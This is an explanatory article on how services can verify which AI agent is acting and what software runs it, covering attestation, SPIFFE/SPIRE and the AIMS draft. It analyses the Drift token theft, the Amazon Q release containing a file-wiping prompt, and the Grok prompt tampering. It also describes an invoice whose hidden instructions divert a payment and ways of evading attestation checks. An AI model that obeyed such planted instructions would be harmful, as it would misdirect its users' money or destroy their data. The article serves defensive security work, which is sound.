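# Agent identity and execution trust: knowing which agent is acting and knowing what software and hardware is running it

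## Who is acting and what is running

An AI agent is a program that uses a language model to choose actions, such as querying a database, sending an email or paying a bill, and carries them out through other software. Much of that software belongs to other organisations, and each of them has to decide whether to accept the agent's requests.

Identity-based trust means relying on an agent because a recognised issuer vouches for its name and the agent proves it holds the matching key or token. Websites and company networks mostly use this kind of trust. Execution-based trust means relying on an agent because evidence shows which software is running it and on what hardware. This evidence comes from remote attestation, in which a machine gives a distant party signed evidence about its hardware and software.

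### The purchasing agent

A manufacturing company might use a purchasing agent that reads incoming invoices, matches each one to an order and calls a bank's programming interface to pay. The agent sends the bank a request to pay €18,400 to a supplier of pump parts. The agent's software is a commercial product that other firms also use, and the company runs its copy on a virtual machine in a rented cloud. The company's security staff have reviewed one version of the software, called P, and do not want any other version to move money.

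The bank sees only the bytes it receives over a network connection. Before it pays, it wants to know that the request comes from the company's agent and that the agent is running P.

### Keys, certificates and tokens

A cryptographic hash function turns a file of any size into a short string, which is 256 bits long in the widely used SHA-256. The same file always produces the same string, and nobody knows a practical way to find a different file that produces the same string as a given file.

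A digital signature uses a pair of keys. The owner keeps the private key secret and shares the public key. Sign(sk, m) takes the private key sk and a message m and produces a signature s. Anyone with the public key pk can run Verify(pk, m, s), which accepts only if the matching private key signed exactly that message.

A public key has no name attached to it. A certificate is a signed file stating that a given public key belongs to a given name. The signer is a certification authority, an organisation the bank already trusts for this purpose.

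Transport Layer Security (TLS), the protocol that protects ordinary web traffic, combines these parts. When the agent connects, the bank's server sends its certificate and signs a record of the messages so far. The agent checks the signature with the public key in the certificate, and compares the name in the certificate with the address it meant to reach. If both checks pass, the agent has confirmed that it reached the bank, and both ends encrypt what they send. This doesn't identify the agent to the bank, because ordinarily only the server presents a certificate. TLS also lets the client present one, in which case the same procedure runs in the other direction. The Internet Engineering Task Force (IETF), which writes many of the internet's technical standards, issued the current specification in July 2026 as *RFC 9846 on The Transport Layer Security (TLS) Protocol Version 1.3*.

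Programs often identify themselves with a bearer token, which *The OAuth 2.0 Authorization Framework* (Jones and Hardt, 2012) defines as a token that any party that holds it can use. A fixed API key works in much the same way, and *AI Identity* (Otsuka, Toyoda and Leung, 2026) reports that 45.6% of organisations run their agents on API keys that several agents share.

A thief who finds a bearer token in a log file can use it. *OAuth 2.0 Demonstrating Proof of Possession (DPoP)* (Fett, Campbell and colleagues) addresses this by tying the token to a key pair. Each request carries a new signature, made with the private key, over the request's method and web address, a timestamp, a unique identifier and a hash of the token. A thief who has the token but not the private key cannot use it.

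Even this leaves a gap, which they illustrate with a bank employee who sits at a bank computer, signs a stack of requests with future dates, and copies them to another machine for later use. Whoever sends those requests has a signature but may never have had the key. A nonce closes this gap. It is an unpredictable value that the server picks and the client has to include in what it signs, so nobody can sign the request before the server picks the value. The nonce provides freshness, which is assurance that someone produced the evidence for this request and did not replay it from an earlier one.

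### Same key, different program

Suppose the bank uses the best of these tools and challenges the agent directly.

1. The bank sends an unpredictable value n.
2. It receives a signature s, with a certificate that links the public key pk to the company's purchasing agent.
3. It finds the certificate in order, and Verify(pk, n, s) accepts.
4. If the signature scheme is sound, the bank may conclude that something with access to the private key sk signed n, and did so after the bank chose n.

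A check that depends on the key alone cannot distinguish P from another program, P′, with the same access to sk. P′ might differ from P only in the line that copies the supplier's account number from the invoice. It receives n, calls the same signing function and returns Sign(sk, n). The function takes the key and the challenge as inputs, but not the program that called it. Under a deterministic signature scheme, P and P′ return identical bytes, and under a randomised scheme, their signatures come from the same distribution. Whatever rule the bank applies to the certificate, the challenge and the signature, it will therefore accept P′ with the same probability as P.

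Some machines keep private keys in a hardware module that signs on request and never releases the key. The module does not show the bank which program is asking for the signatures. Fett and colleagues point out that an attacker who runs code inside the client cannot copy such a key, but can keep producing valid proofs that servers will accept for as long as the client is online. The module therefore limits only how long the attacker can use the key and from where.

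TLS has the same limit. *Security Goals and Use Cases for Integrating Remote Attestation* (Mihalcea, Sardar and colleagues, 2026), a working draft at the IETF, notes that a compromised machine can still present a valid certificate and keep its peers' trust. *Who Governs the Machine?* (Kurtz and Krawiecka, 2026) applies the point to AI agents, which can present a correctly issued credential while running a compromised model or running on a machine that someone has tampered with.

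The bank can also check the payment itself, and a payment to an unfamiliar account might set off a fraud alarm. But a careful attacker will write P′ to make payments that look ordinary.

The one premise open to challenge in this argument is that P′ has the same access to the key as P. Key release mechanisms examine a program before giving it the key. If such a mechanism gave the key to P and withheld it from P′, a signature would carry information about the program, but the bank would be relying on that examination and on whoever carried it out.

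### What remote attestation adds

When a machine loads software or configuration, it records a cryptographic hash of it, called a measurement. If P′ differs from P by a single character, its measurement differs too. A program that reported its own measurement could report a false one, so the report has to come from a part of the machine that the program cannot alter. One candidate is a trusted execution environment (TEE), a part of a processor that isolates code and data from the machine's operator and can attest to them. Intel TDX, AMD SEV-SNP and Arm CCA are TEEs that can hold a whole virtual machine, which is then called a confidential virtual machine. The processor signs the measurements with an attestation key that the hardware protects and the chip maker certifies.

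The IETF's reference vocabulary for all this is RFC 9334, which Birkholz, Thaler and colleagues, in *Remote ATtestation procedureS (RATS) Architecture*, wrote to cover any make of processor. Its roles fit the purchasing agent as follows:

- The attester is the machine that runs the agent. It produces evidence, the signed statement that contains the measurements.
- The verifier checks the evidence against reference values, which are measurements that someone has approved in advance. Here it might be a service that the bank runs or hires.
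- The relying party is the bank's payment interface. It takes the verifier's result and decides, by rules of its own, whether to pay.
- The endorser is the chip maker, which vouches that the attestation key sits in genuine hardware.
- The reference value provider could be the software vendor, or the company's security staff after their review of P. Either would publish the measurement of P.

The verifier and the relying party apply separate policies. A verifier can correctly report that the machine runs P on a genuine chip, and the bank can still refuse the payment, for example because its own rules require newer firmware.

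Birkholz and colleagues describe two routes for these messages. In the passport model, the attester sends its evidence to the verifier, receives a signed result, and shows that result to any relying party. In the background-check model, the attester gives its evidence to the relying party, which forwards it to the verifier and waits for the result. Mihalcea and colleagues prefer the background check when freshness matters most, and the passport when speed matters most or the verifier may be unreachable. A bank about to release money would probably want the background check.

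Freshness is harder to establish for attestation evidence than for a plain signature. The verifier can supply a nonce for the attester to sign along with the measurements. This shows that the signature is recent, but the machine may have recorded the measurements at start-up weeks before. Birkholz and colleagues add that the machine's state may change immediately after it produces the evidence, so the relying party can only reduce the time between the evidence being produced and being relied on to a level it is willing to accept.

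Their first example of using attestation is a bank system that refuses to transact with another system unless that system is known to be in a good state. It is unclear how far banks have moved toward this. *Attested Agent Payment Authorization* (2026), an individual IETF draft, claimed in August 2026 that no deployed system consults an attestation before releasing funds. That claim is one person's word, since an individual draft has no standing as a standard. Hawkins, who wrote the draft, replaced it with a *Notice of Discontinuation* (2026) on 27 August.

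### Same program, different owner

Now suppose the bank goes over to measurements entirely and pays any agent that proves it is running P.

Another customer of the same software vendor rents a machine of the same type and loads P. The measurement is a hash of the program, so this machine records the same measurement as the company's. The chip maker has certified both machines' attestation keys. A verifier that checks only for a genuine chip and an approved measurement must accept both machines, and if the other customer asks for €18,400 from the company's account, the bank has no grounds to refuse. The software is behaving as its reviewers expected, but it is acting for someone other than the company.

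Birkholz and colleagues make the same point with laptops. A firm that checks the health of machines joining its network wants to admit only the healthy laptops it owns, not every healthy laptop from the same manufacturer. The problem is worse for AI agents because they are so easy to copy. Otsuka and colleagues note that anyone who has a model's weights can run many instances at once, and they conclude that nobody can keep an instance unique without tying it to hardware.

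The attestation key that signs evidence identifies a chip at most. In a rented cloud the chip belongs to the provider and may later serve a different tenant. To protect privacy, some attestation schemes conceal even the chip and reveal only that the signer is one of a large set of genuine devices. Somebody therefore has to keep a list that links chips to companies, and that list is an identity system. Birkholz and colleagues mention that the verifier can store the keys of particular devices, or the owner can run its own endorser, which vouches only for devices the owner has.

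Writing the company's name into the configuration that the machine measures doesn't distinguish it from a stranger's machine either, because the stranger can copy the file, name included, and get the same hash. Telling the two machines apart requires a secret that the stranger lacks. Such a secret is a credential, because it lets its holder act under the company's name.

Methods that don't rely on special hardware have the same difficulty. *Binding Agent ID* (2025) proposes using the program itself as the agent's identity. It uses a zero-knowledge virtual machine, a system that produces a mathematical proof that a given program turned given inputs into a given output. The proof shows both that program P returned output y when run on public and private inputs, and that P matches a published commitment C, a short value that works like a hash. Any change to P changes the commitment, so the proof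 fails. This answers the argument about P and P′ without a trusted chip. But two copies of P have the same commitment, so the commitment alone cannot distinguish the company's copy from a stranger's.

The two arguments are independent of each other, and together they leave four cases:

| Identity | Software | In the example | Credential check | Measurement check |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Right | Right (P) | The company's agent pays the pump supplier, as its staff intended | Passes | Passes |
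| Right | Wrong (P′) | An intruder has altered the company's agent so that it swaps the supplier's account number | Passes | Fails |
| Wrong | Right (P) | Another customer of the same product asks for money from the company's account | Fails | Passes |
| Wrong | Wrong (P′) | A fraudster's own script asks for the money | Fails | Fails |

Both of the bank's checks can pass even when they cover different machines. Suppose the intruder runs P′ with the company's key and also rents a machine elsewhere that runs a genuine copy of P. When the bank asks for evidence, P′ fetches it from the rented machine and passes it on. The signature verifies, the measurements match, and P′ gets the money. The bank lacks a binding, a cryptographic link showing that two pieces of evidence concern the same endpoint, key or connection. The standards for bindings are unfinished, and the IETF's *Secure Evidence and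 Attestation Transport (seat)* working group has the task of writing a standard for TLS.

### Three questions to ask of any evidence

The bank can test any credential or attestation by asking what it identifies, who vouches for it, and what could change without showing up in it.

Evidence often identifies something narrower than "the agent". Otsuka and colleagues separate four kinds of identity that people confuse. A hash of the weights identifies a model. A system prompt and a set of tool permissions define a configured agent. A workload identity, which is a name and short-lived credential that an issuer gives to a running program, identifies one process on one host. They write that it "authenticates the container and not the content". A delegated token identifies the person or firm on whose behalf the process acts. For the pump invoice, the bank needs the delegated kind because the money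 belongs to the company, while an auditor investigating a bad payment would also ask about the model and the prompt. An API key shared by ten agents identifies only the group, so the bank cannot tell which agent sent the request.

A certificate rests on the certification authority, while attestation evidence rests on the chip maker and whoever approved the reference value. The chip maker vouches for the key but not for the quality of P. Whoever approved the reference value makes that judgement, and if the company's staff missed a bug in P, the buggy program will still match. Kurtz and Krawiecka likewise say that the assurance from a signed agent tool is only as good as the signer's evaluation before signing.

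The program, model and machine behind a valid certificate can all change, provided the new program can still use the key. Attestation can reveal many of these changes, but not changes to anything it doesn't measure or changes made after the measurement. In *Dynamic Attestation for AI Agent Communication*, Jiang and Wang (2025) note that operators may update an agent's model, tools and policies while a TLS connection stays open, which makes evidence from the start of the connection out of date. They want the other side to be able to demand new evidence before any high-impact operation. Their draft expired in May 2026, but Mihalcea and colleagues have taken up the requirement and give the start of a payment as one example.

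Fresh evidence would still not cover what the agent reads. Kurtz and Krawiecka argue that attesting a program attests its behaviour only when the code fixes in advance what the program will do, and a language model's reasoning is not fixed in this way. Suppose the pump supplier's invoice contains hidden text telling the agent to use a different account number. If the agent follows the instruction, P is unchanged, so the bank still receives a valid signature from the company's key and measurements that match the approved version, and it sends the €18,400 to the wrong account.

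## Three incidents in which the credential was valid and the software was not as expected

In 2025 three companies had to explain unapproved actions taken under the name of one of their AI products. At Salesloft, an intruder stole the access tokens of a chat agent called Drift and used them from other software. At Amazon Web Services (AWS), an outsider got a harmful prompt into an official release of a coding assistant. At xAI, someone changed the Grok chatbot's instructions without going through review. The first case involved a stolen credential, the second an altered release and the third an altered configuration, and a check that catches one can miss the others.

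### Salesloft Drift: a stolen credential

Drift is a chat agent that companies put on their websites to talk to visitors. Many of these companies connect it to Salesforce, where they keep customer records and support tickets. Each connection uses OAuth tokens, which give Drift standing permission to use the company's Salesforce account. Drift kept its customers' tokens in its own cloud environment.

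According to Salesloft's *Trust Center*, the page where the company posted its updates, the intruder had access to its account on GitHub, a service for storing source code, from March to June 2025. They downloaded code from several repositories and added a guest user. They then got into Drift's cloud environment and took the tokens. CyberScoop noted in September that Salesloft had not explained how the intruder got into the GitHub account. Salesloft also didn't explain this in the summary it published after the security firm Mandiant finished its investigation on 30 September.

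An intruder stole data from Salesforce accounts from 8 August to at least 18 August, according to *Widespread Data Theft Targets Salesforce Instances via Salesloft Drift* (Larsen, Lin and colleagues, 2025), an advisory from Google's threat intelligence group. The intruder exported large amounts of data and searched it for passwords and keys to other systems. Larsen and colleagues do not attribute the thefts to a flaw in Salesforce's core platform. Google told The Hacker News (2025) that it knew of more than 700 potentially affected organisations, though later accounts often omit "potentially".

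Cloudflare (2025), a network and security company, was one of the victims and published a timeline of the intrusion. The intruder logged in to its account with the stolen credential on 12 August at 22:14 UTC and spent much of the next few days counting records and studying how Cloudflare handles support cases. On 17 August they copied the text of the cases in just over three minutes, then deleted the export job to hide the theft. Cloudflare reconstructed what happened from the remaining logs. Customers sometimes paste keys into support tickets, and Cloudflare found 104 of its own API tokens in the stolen text. It had seen no suspicious use of the tokens but replaced them all.

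The relying party in this case was Salesforce's programming interface, which applied whatever access rules each customer had set. It received a valid token for the Drift integration, but scripts and general-purpose tools had sent it, some running on rented cloud machines and some connecting through Tor, a network that hides a user's location.

Salesforce could also see each connection's user-agent string and network address. The user-agent string is a label that client software writes to describe itself. One label in the logs, "Salesforce-Multi-Org-Fetcher/1.0", looks odd for a website chat agent, but a more careful intruder could have copied Drift's. The network address is harder to fake. Salesloft had a list of the addresses that all Drift traffic should come from, and after the theft it told its partners to treat any successful login from elsewhere as suspect. The logs therefore contained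 a usable warning sign from the first login, but the login at Cloudflare still succeeded.

Salesloft detected a problem in Drift and, with Salesforce, revoked all of Drift's active tokens on 20 August. Cloudflare learned of the theft only when the two companies notified it on 23 August, six days after the intruder had finished there. Salesloft at first believed that the theft involved only Salesforce connections. On 28 August Google confirmed that the intruder had also used tokens from Drift's email integration to read mail in a very small number of Google Workspace accounts on 9 August. Larsen and colleagues then told customers to treat every token stored in Drift or connected to it as compromised.

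Salesforce cut off Salesloft's other products as a precaution, and that connection was restored on 7 September (SecurityWeek, 2025). Drift went offline on 5 September and came back on 16 September, after Salesloft replaced its credentials. Salesloft could invalidate the OAuth tokens centrally, but customers who had connected Drift with API keys had to revoke those keys themselves.

Okta's experience comes close to a controlled comparison. Its article *The Salesloft incident* (2025) describes attempts to use a stolen Drift token against Okta's own Salesforce account, which failed because Okta had told Salesforce to accept connections only from approved addresses. Okta sells identity software and uses the article to promote some of it, and nobody outside the company has confirmed the account. Still, the account is specific. Okta matched the failed attempts against the addresses and tool names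 that Google had published.

Okta also recommends sender-constrained tokens such as DPoP. If Drift had used them, the intruder would also have needed the matching private keys. But the intruder was inside the environment where Drift kept its tokens, and could probably have copied the keys too if they were stored there as ordinary files.

Attestation would have helped here if a machine could get the private key only after proving that it was running the approved Drift program, and if that program kept the key inside a TEE. The intruder could still have copied the tokens but could not have used them, because their own tools would have failed the check needed to get the key. Address limits don't give the same protection against an intruder who is already inside the supplier, because requests sent from Drift's own network would have come from an approved address.

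An intruder who controlled enough of Drift's surroundings might still have got around the protection by making the genuine program run the queries for them. They might also have used their access to the source code to change Drift itself. Salesloft's account gives no sign that they did so, but if they had, the protection would have worked only if someone noticed the change before approving the new version.

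Address limits take much less work than any of this, and many companies evidently had not set them. Okta's *First Drift, now Gainsight* (2025) reports that attackers did the same thing from late October 2025 with tokens taken from Gainsight, another supplier whose software connects to Salesforce. Okta mentions tokens for more than 200 organisations. Like Drift, Gainsight had published its address ranges before the attack.

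### Amazon Q: an altered release

The Amazon Q Developer extension adds an AI coding assistant to Visual Studio Code, a code editor. SC Media's *Amazon Q extension for VS Code reportedly injected with ‘wiper’ prompt* (2025) reports more than 964,000 installs. Anyone can read the extension's source code and propose changes to it. A person who claimed responsibility for the incident said they had proposed a change on 13 July 2025 and received administrator credentials as a result. On 17 July AWS released version 1.84.0, which contained a prompt instructing an AI agent to delete the user's files and cloud resources.

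404 Media's *Hacker Plants Computer 'Wiping' Commands in Amazon's AI Coding Agent* made the incident public. The hacker told its reporter that they wanted to expose Amazon's AI "security theater" and could have done far more damage. The outlet judged the prompt unlikely to wipe a computer.

The first version of AWS's *Security Update for Amazon Q Developer Extension for Visual Studio Code* (2025), dated 23 July, reported that someone had "attempted" a potentially unapproved change and that the issue had affected no end users. In its 25 July update, AWS acknowledged that it had distributed the malicious code with the extension, but said a syntax error had kept the code from executing.

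Even the corrected version is a little too reassuring. According to Tenable's *CVE-2025-8217*, an entry in a catalogue of software flaws, the injected code ran when a user launched the extension, but the error stopped it from calling the Amazon Q command-line tool. The security firm Wiz agrees in *CodeBreach* that the code ran on users' machines and then failed because of a typo. AWS maintains that no customer lost data, and none of these accounts contradicts that. But only the intruder's mistake protected users, since the code had already passed every check between the repository and their machines. McLaughlin, writing in *The Information*, thought AWS had failed to own up to the problem.

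The cause was a GitHub token with more permissions than it should have had, included in the extension's configuration for CodeBuild, the AWS service that turns source code into finished software. In a separate bulletin, AWS (2025) explained that an outsider's proposed change could expose such a token if CodeBuild processed the change automatically. With the token, the intruder could write to the repository directly, and the release process automatically included what they wrote. AWS doesn't describe anyone reading and approving the change.

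A developer installing the update saw a new version from the usual publisher in the usual place. If the prompt had worked, the cloud services it targeted would probably have received deletion requests carrying the developer's own valid credentials. Neither the update's source nor the credentials would have given any reason to suspect the software. After a report that it credited to security researchers, AWS revoked and replaced the credentials, removed the code, released version 1.85.0 and withdrew 1.84.0 from distribution.

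Suppose each developer's machine could have produced attestation evidence about the extension, and a verifier had compared it with reference values from AWS. On 17 July the evidence would have contained the hash of version 1.84.0, which would also have been AWS's reference value for its newest release. The verifier would have correctly reported that the machine was running the official release, but it would not have detected the harmful text, because the text had been added before the release.

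The measurement becomes useful once somebody knows a release is bad. AWS's updated bulletin includes the SHA-256 hash of version 1.84.0, so a verifier could have started rejecting a value it had accepted a few days before. A company could also have found the machines that still had the old version and blocked them from its cloud accounts. That would have mattered if the code had worked and AWS had needed to contain it quickly, but it would not have protected anyone who launched the extension in the days before the warning.

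A better approval step was needed to prevent the incident. AWS could have given the build token narrower permissions, or required a second person to read every change before release. A customer could also have set its own reference values, as the manufacturing company with the purchasing agent does when its staff review P. Version 1.84.0 would then have waited for a reviewer, who could easily have recognised a prompt telling an agent to delete everything. But every other update would wait too, including version 1.85.0, which removed the harmful code, and few customers have the staff to read each release of each tool they use. A public log of approved software would help to a more limited extent, because outsiders could see which releases a vendor has approved, but not whether anyone at the vendor read them.

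AWS's January 2026 bulletin, *Unanchored ACCOUNT_ID webhook filters for CodeBuild*, lists four more of its public repositories with this weakness. Their filters were configured too loosely to restrict CodeBuild to trusted contributors, which could have let in inappropriate code. One of the four holds the toolkit that JavaScript programs use to call AWS services.

### Grok: an altered configuration

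On 14 May 2025 Grok, xAI's chatbot on the social network X, began bringing up claims of "white genocide" in South Africa in unrelated conversations. In one example from VentureBeat, someone had asked why enterprise software is hard to replace. The replies came from Grok's usual account on X. Users could tell that something had changed only from what Grok wrote, and they spread the news by posting screenshots.

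xAI explained itself in a post that Engadget's *Grok kept talking about 'white genocide' due to an 'unauthorized modification'* (2025) reproduces with a date of 16 May. At about 3:15 a.m. Pacific time on 14 May, according to the company, someone made an unauthorised change to the bot's system prompt, the standing instructions that a model receives along with each question. The change directed Grok to give a specific response on a political topic. It broke xAI's policies and got round the review that prompt changes normally go through.

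As far as xAI has disclosed, only the prompt had changed since the day before, and the program and the model were the same. The company did not name the person responsible, publish the altered prompt or explain how the change had avoided review. Grok generated a reply to one user saying that a rogue employee had made the change. That reply is weak evidence for the same reason as a program's report of its own measurement, because it comes from the system in question.

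It was also the second such explanation in three months. In February, Grok had briefly suppressed sources that discussed Elon Musk and Donald Trump spreading misinformation, and xAI co-founder Igor Babuschkin blamed an employee who had changed the prompt without approval.

Outsiders couldn't establish how much the May change had caused. Grok also questioned the Holocaust death toll that month. NPR's *Elon Musk's AI chatbot, Grok, started calling itself 'MechaHitler'* (2025) treats this and the South African replies as one incident that xAI attributed to the unauthorised change. The Decoder (2025) reported that xAI had not clarified whether the two were connected. Settling the question would require a record of which prompt produced which reply, and xAI has not published one.

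xAI promised three remedies. It would publish Grok's system prompts on GitHub, add checks so that employees could not change a prompt without review, and set up a team to watch Grok's answers around the clock.

Attestation would have helped only if the evidence covered the prompt. Measurements of just the program and the model's weights would have been the same on 13 May and 14 May, and a verifier would have accepted both. If the measurements had included the prompt, the hash would have changed as soon as a machine loaded the new text, but including the prompt is harder than it sounds for an agent built from many parts.

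The result would then have depended on who could approve a prompt. If xAI's reviewers had published the reference value and the person who changed the prompt could not replace it, the new measurement would not have matched any approved value. A verifier could have raised an alarm or blocked the bot before most Americans were awake. If the same person could also have approved the new value, the evidence would have matched and nobody would have received a warning. xAI's statement isn't detailed enough to show which case was closer to its actual arrangements.

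Even approval by the right people does not guarantee that a prompt is safe. In July 2025 Grok started calling itself "MechaHitler" and posting antisemitic content, and NPR reported that xAI removed a directive from Grok's prompt on 8 July. If that directive had passed xAI's own review, which seems possible, a verifier would have found an approved prompt on an approved machine. Users would have needed someone outside xAI to judge the wording.

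The July episode also tested xAI's first remedy. In explaining what had gone wrong, the company quoted some of the prompt text it blamed, including a line telling Grok not to be afraid of offending people who are politically correct. The software developer Simon Willison looked for that line in the history of the published prompts and did not find it. He noted that xAI updated the repository by hand and urged the company to publish each new prompt automatically when it went into use.

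The public file therefore showed what xAI had uploaded, and users had to trust that Grok was using the same text. Measuring the prompt could reduce the need for that trust. Anyone could hash the published file and compare the result with the measurement in signed evidence from the machines that run Grok, and a missing line would produce a mismatch. However, the files xAI publishes are templates that software fills in before the model receives them, so a matching hash would confirm the template but not the text inserted into it.

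## How an agent gets its identity under SPIFFE and the IETF's AIMS draft

A company can avoid long-lived bearer tokens like Drift's by giving each running program a workload identity, with a credential that expires within hours and renews automatically. *AI Agent Authentication and Authorization* (Kasselman, Lombardo and colleagues, 2026) recommends this for AI agents.

The AIMS draft, by Kasselman and colleagues at companies including AWS, Okta and OpenAI, explains how to combine existing protocols and proposes no new one. It relies chiefly on OAuth and the Secure Production Identity Framework for Everyone (SPIFFE), an open specification for naming programs and proving those names. The first version came out in March 2026 and the fourth in July. An IETF working group, Workload Identity in Multi System Environments (WIMSE), then adopted the draft, and by 9 September Kasselman and colleagues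 had replaced it with a group document, draft-ietf-wimse-aims.

### Agents as workloads

A workload is a running program. Kasselman and colleagues define an agent as a workload that repeatedly calls a language model and a set of tools until the model's output or the agent's own logic ends the task. Under this definition, the model is not part of the agent. In the purchasing example, the program on the rented virtual machine gets the name, and the language model is a service it calls, like the bank's payment interface.

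The draft's name for the whole arrangement is an Agent Identity Management System (AIMS), and it has six layers. For the purchasing agent, from the bottom up, they would be:

- Identifier: one unique name, such as spiffe://manufacturer.example/finance/purchasing.
- Credentials: a certificate or token that ties this name to a key.
- Provisioning: the issue and renewal of the credential while the agent runs.
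- Authentication: the agent's proof to the bank that it holds the key.
- Authorization: the rules on what the agent may do, which usually reach the bank in an OAuth access token.
- Monitoring, observability and remediation: logs of what the agent did, and signals that tell other systems to cut off its access.

Policy and compliance apply to every layer.

Kasselman and colleagues call static API keys an "antipattern" for agent identity. Anyone who holds such a key can use it, it doesn't identify the agent, and it usually stays valid for a long time because it is awkward to replace.

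The July version also forbids giving the language model access to any credential, because hidden instructions in a document might cause the model to reveal it. Yaron Sheffer, who co-wrote two of the WIMSE group's other drafts, had asked for this rule in a June review. Bu (2026) quotes the review in full in *Re: Review of draft-klrc-aiagent-auth*.

### Attestation in the AIMS draft

In March, Kasselman and colleagues made attestation a separate layer. They compared it to the identity check a person goes through before opening an account, and wrote that an agent needs a way to show what it is, how it started and what conditions it is running under.

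By July, Kasselman and colleagues had removed the layer and moved its contents into provisioning under the name "posture assessment", which means evaluating signals about the agent, its software and its surroundings. The signals may include evidence from a TEE, measurements of the software, records of where the software came from, information from the cloud platform, and the operator's own assertions. They can determine whether the agent gets a credential, which name the credential carries and how long it lasts. The draft requires no particular mechanism, evidence format or type of verifier.

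The March version, which used the old name, also let each deployment choose the mechanism and listed operator assertions as one option. Under either version, the manufacturing company could issue the purchasing agent a certificate on its own staff's word that the machine is in order. The bank therefore cannot infer from an AIMS credential that anyone measured P. A credential may carry attestation evidence, but if it doesn't, the bank has to ask the company what it checked.

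It would also have to check when the agent's posture was assessed. Sheffer wanted the draft to mention live checks, such as a fresh attestation inside an individual message, for high-risk cases, which might well include an €18,400 payment. The July version still places posture assessment at the issue and renewal of credentials.

Other WIMSE documents may yet add hardware evidence. Under the group's charter, reproduced in *Workload Identity in Multi System Environments (wimse) Internet Drafts*, the group will not define software provenance or supply chain management, but its tokens should be able to carry platform attestation. In June 2026 the IETF's *Workload Identity in Multi System Environments (wimse)* page listed several individual drafts proposing ways to do this, including one for putting remote attestation evidence inside workload identity tokens. The group had not adopted any of them.

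### How SPIRE issues a certificate

Most of the detail that AIMS leaves open depends on the software that issues the credentials. A company that uses SPIRE, the main implementation of SPIFFE, runs a server, which holds the signing keys, and a helper program on every machine. SPIRE calls the helper an "agent", but it has nothing to do with AI, and the term "node agent" avoids confusion.

An administrator first writes a registration entry on the server. The entry pairs a SPIFFE name with selectors, which are properties that a program must have to receive that name. SPIFFE's *SPIRE Concepts* describes the rest of the process for a machine rented from AWS. For the purchasing agent it would go like this:

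1. The node agent starts on the company's virtual machine, obtains an identity document for the machine from the cloud provider, and sends it to the SPIRE server.
2. The server checks the document with the provider and may collect further facts, such as the machine's tags. It then issues the node agent a certificate of its own.
3. The server sends the node agent the registration entries that apply to this machine. The node agent requests a certificate for each one, the server signs them, and the node agent stores them.
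4. The purchasing agent starts and asks the node agent for its identity over a local socket, a channel between programs on the same machine. It doesn't need a password or token to ask.
5. The node agent asks the operating system's kernel which process is calling. It looks up the properties of that process, such as its user ID and file path, and may also question other software on the machine.
6. The node agent compares these properties with the selectors. If they match an entry, it hands over the certificate and the private key.

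The certificate lasts one hour by default, and the node agent replaces it before it expires (Vega, 2020, *SPIFFE/SPIRE Security Self-assessment*). SPIRE can also issue a signed token instead, for networks where a proxy between the two programs makes certificates impractical. Vega advises using certificates whenever possible, because an attacker who intercepts a token can replay it.

With this process, an operator doesn't have to store a long-lived secret next to the program. But the server signs the purchasing agent's certificate in step 3, before anything has inspected that agent's process, and relies on the node agent to give the certificate to the right program. An intruder who took over the node agent could probably collect every identity registered for that machine, though not those registered only for other machines.

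SPIFFE's documentation calls steps 1 and 2 "node attestation" and steps 5 and 6 "workload attestation". The word means something different here than in remote attestation, which produces evidence signed with a key that the machine's administrator can't reach. In SPIRE, attestation means establishing a program's identity from facts supplied by trusted third parties, which in the example are the cloud provider and the machine's own operating system. SPIRE's workload check relies on information from the kernel, and whoever controls the machine controls the kernel. A vendor can therefore truthfully describe an agent as "attested by SPIRE" when no hardware has measured anything.

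SPIRE can use hardware in the node check. SPIFFE's *SPIRE Agent Configuration Reference* lists a plugin that identifies a machine by a certificate tied to its Trusted Platform Module (TPM), a chip that stores keys. Cofide, a company with its own SPIRE-based product, puts a hash of a TPM key into the node's name. This lets the server identify the machine more reliably, but the key stays the same whatever software the machine runs. Operators can write their own plugins, so a team could add a check of real attestation evidence, but the bank would have to find out whether the company had done so.

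### The purchasing agent under two rules

Suppose the company runs the purchasing agent on Kubernetes, a system that starts and supervises programs across a group of machines. Kubernetes starts each program from a container image, a package of the program and the files it needs. It also gives the program a service account, a name Kubernetes uses for permissions.

The company's first registration entry has two selectors, which require the program to run in the part of the cluster named "finance" and to have the service account "purchasing". An entry in SPIFFE's getting-started guide for Kubernetes has the same form. P meets both conditions, so it receives its certificate and pays the pump supplier.

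An intruder then gets permission to deploy software in "finance". They replace the image with one that contains P′ and leave the service account unchanged. When P′ requests an identity, the node agent queries the kubelet, the part of Kubernetes that runs on each machine, and the kubelet correctly reports the service account "purchasing". The selectors match, so P′ receives a certificate with the same name as P's, and the bank accepts it. SPIRE has worked as designed, because the rule doesn't specify which program must be running.

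In the company's second attempt, staff review P and add its image's digest, a hash of the image's contents, to the entry. The digest serves as a reference value. P′ comes from an image with a different digest, so it matches no entry and gets no certificate. Vega gives a similar example, in which a payments service must run on a machine in a particular security group, with a particular service account and from a particular image.

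Under the second rule, someone has to review each new version the vendor releases and change the entry, or the updated agent will start without an identity and invoices will go unpaid. Matching the image's tag, a readable label such as "version 2.4", would reduce this work because the tag needn't change with every build, but somebody could upload a different image under the same tag. SPIRL's *Docker Workload Attestor*, the documentation for a commercial product, warns of this and recommends the digest for policies that need a fixed image. An administrator should also check what a selector returns in practice, since one named "image_id" may contain an image's name.

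Programs that run outside containers need another kind of rule. Cofide lists the SHA-256 hash of the program file among the properties a selector can use. This works well for a program compiled into a single file. But many AI agents are Python scripts, and the program file running them is normally the Python interpreter, so the hash would stay the same if somebody rewrote the script.

The two Kubernetes rules give different results for some changes and the same result for others:

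| Change | Service account only | Service account and image digest |
|---|---|---|
| Someone deploys P′ in a new image | Still gets the certificate | Gets no certificate |
| Someone edits a prompt stored inside the image and deploys the result | Still gets the certificate | Gets no certificate |
| Someone edits a prompt that the agent loads from a database | Still gets the certificate | Still gets the certificate |
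| The model's provider puts a new model behind the same web address | Still gets the certificate | Still gets the certificate |
| An administrator of the machine alters P after it starts | Still gets the certificate | Still gets the certificate |

The prompt and the model matter most for an AI agent, but companies often keep both outside the image. They may want to adjust a prompt without rebuilding the software, and many rent their model from a provider. If a company put the prompt in the image, the digest would cover it. The same would work for a model if the company had the weights, but not for a model it reaches over the internet.

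An administrator with full control of the virtual machine could get round the second rule in several ways. They could let P start normally and receive its certificate, then change P's code in memory. They could copy the private key out of the process and use it from another computer until the certificate expires, then copy the next key. They could also tamper with the kubelet so that it reports P's digest while P′ runs. Vega noted in 2020 that the node agent, as configured for Kubernetes, did not verify that it was talking to the genuine kubelet, although a setting could turn this check on. The check would stop a fake kubelet on the machine, but not an administrator who had modified the real one.

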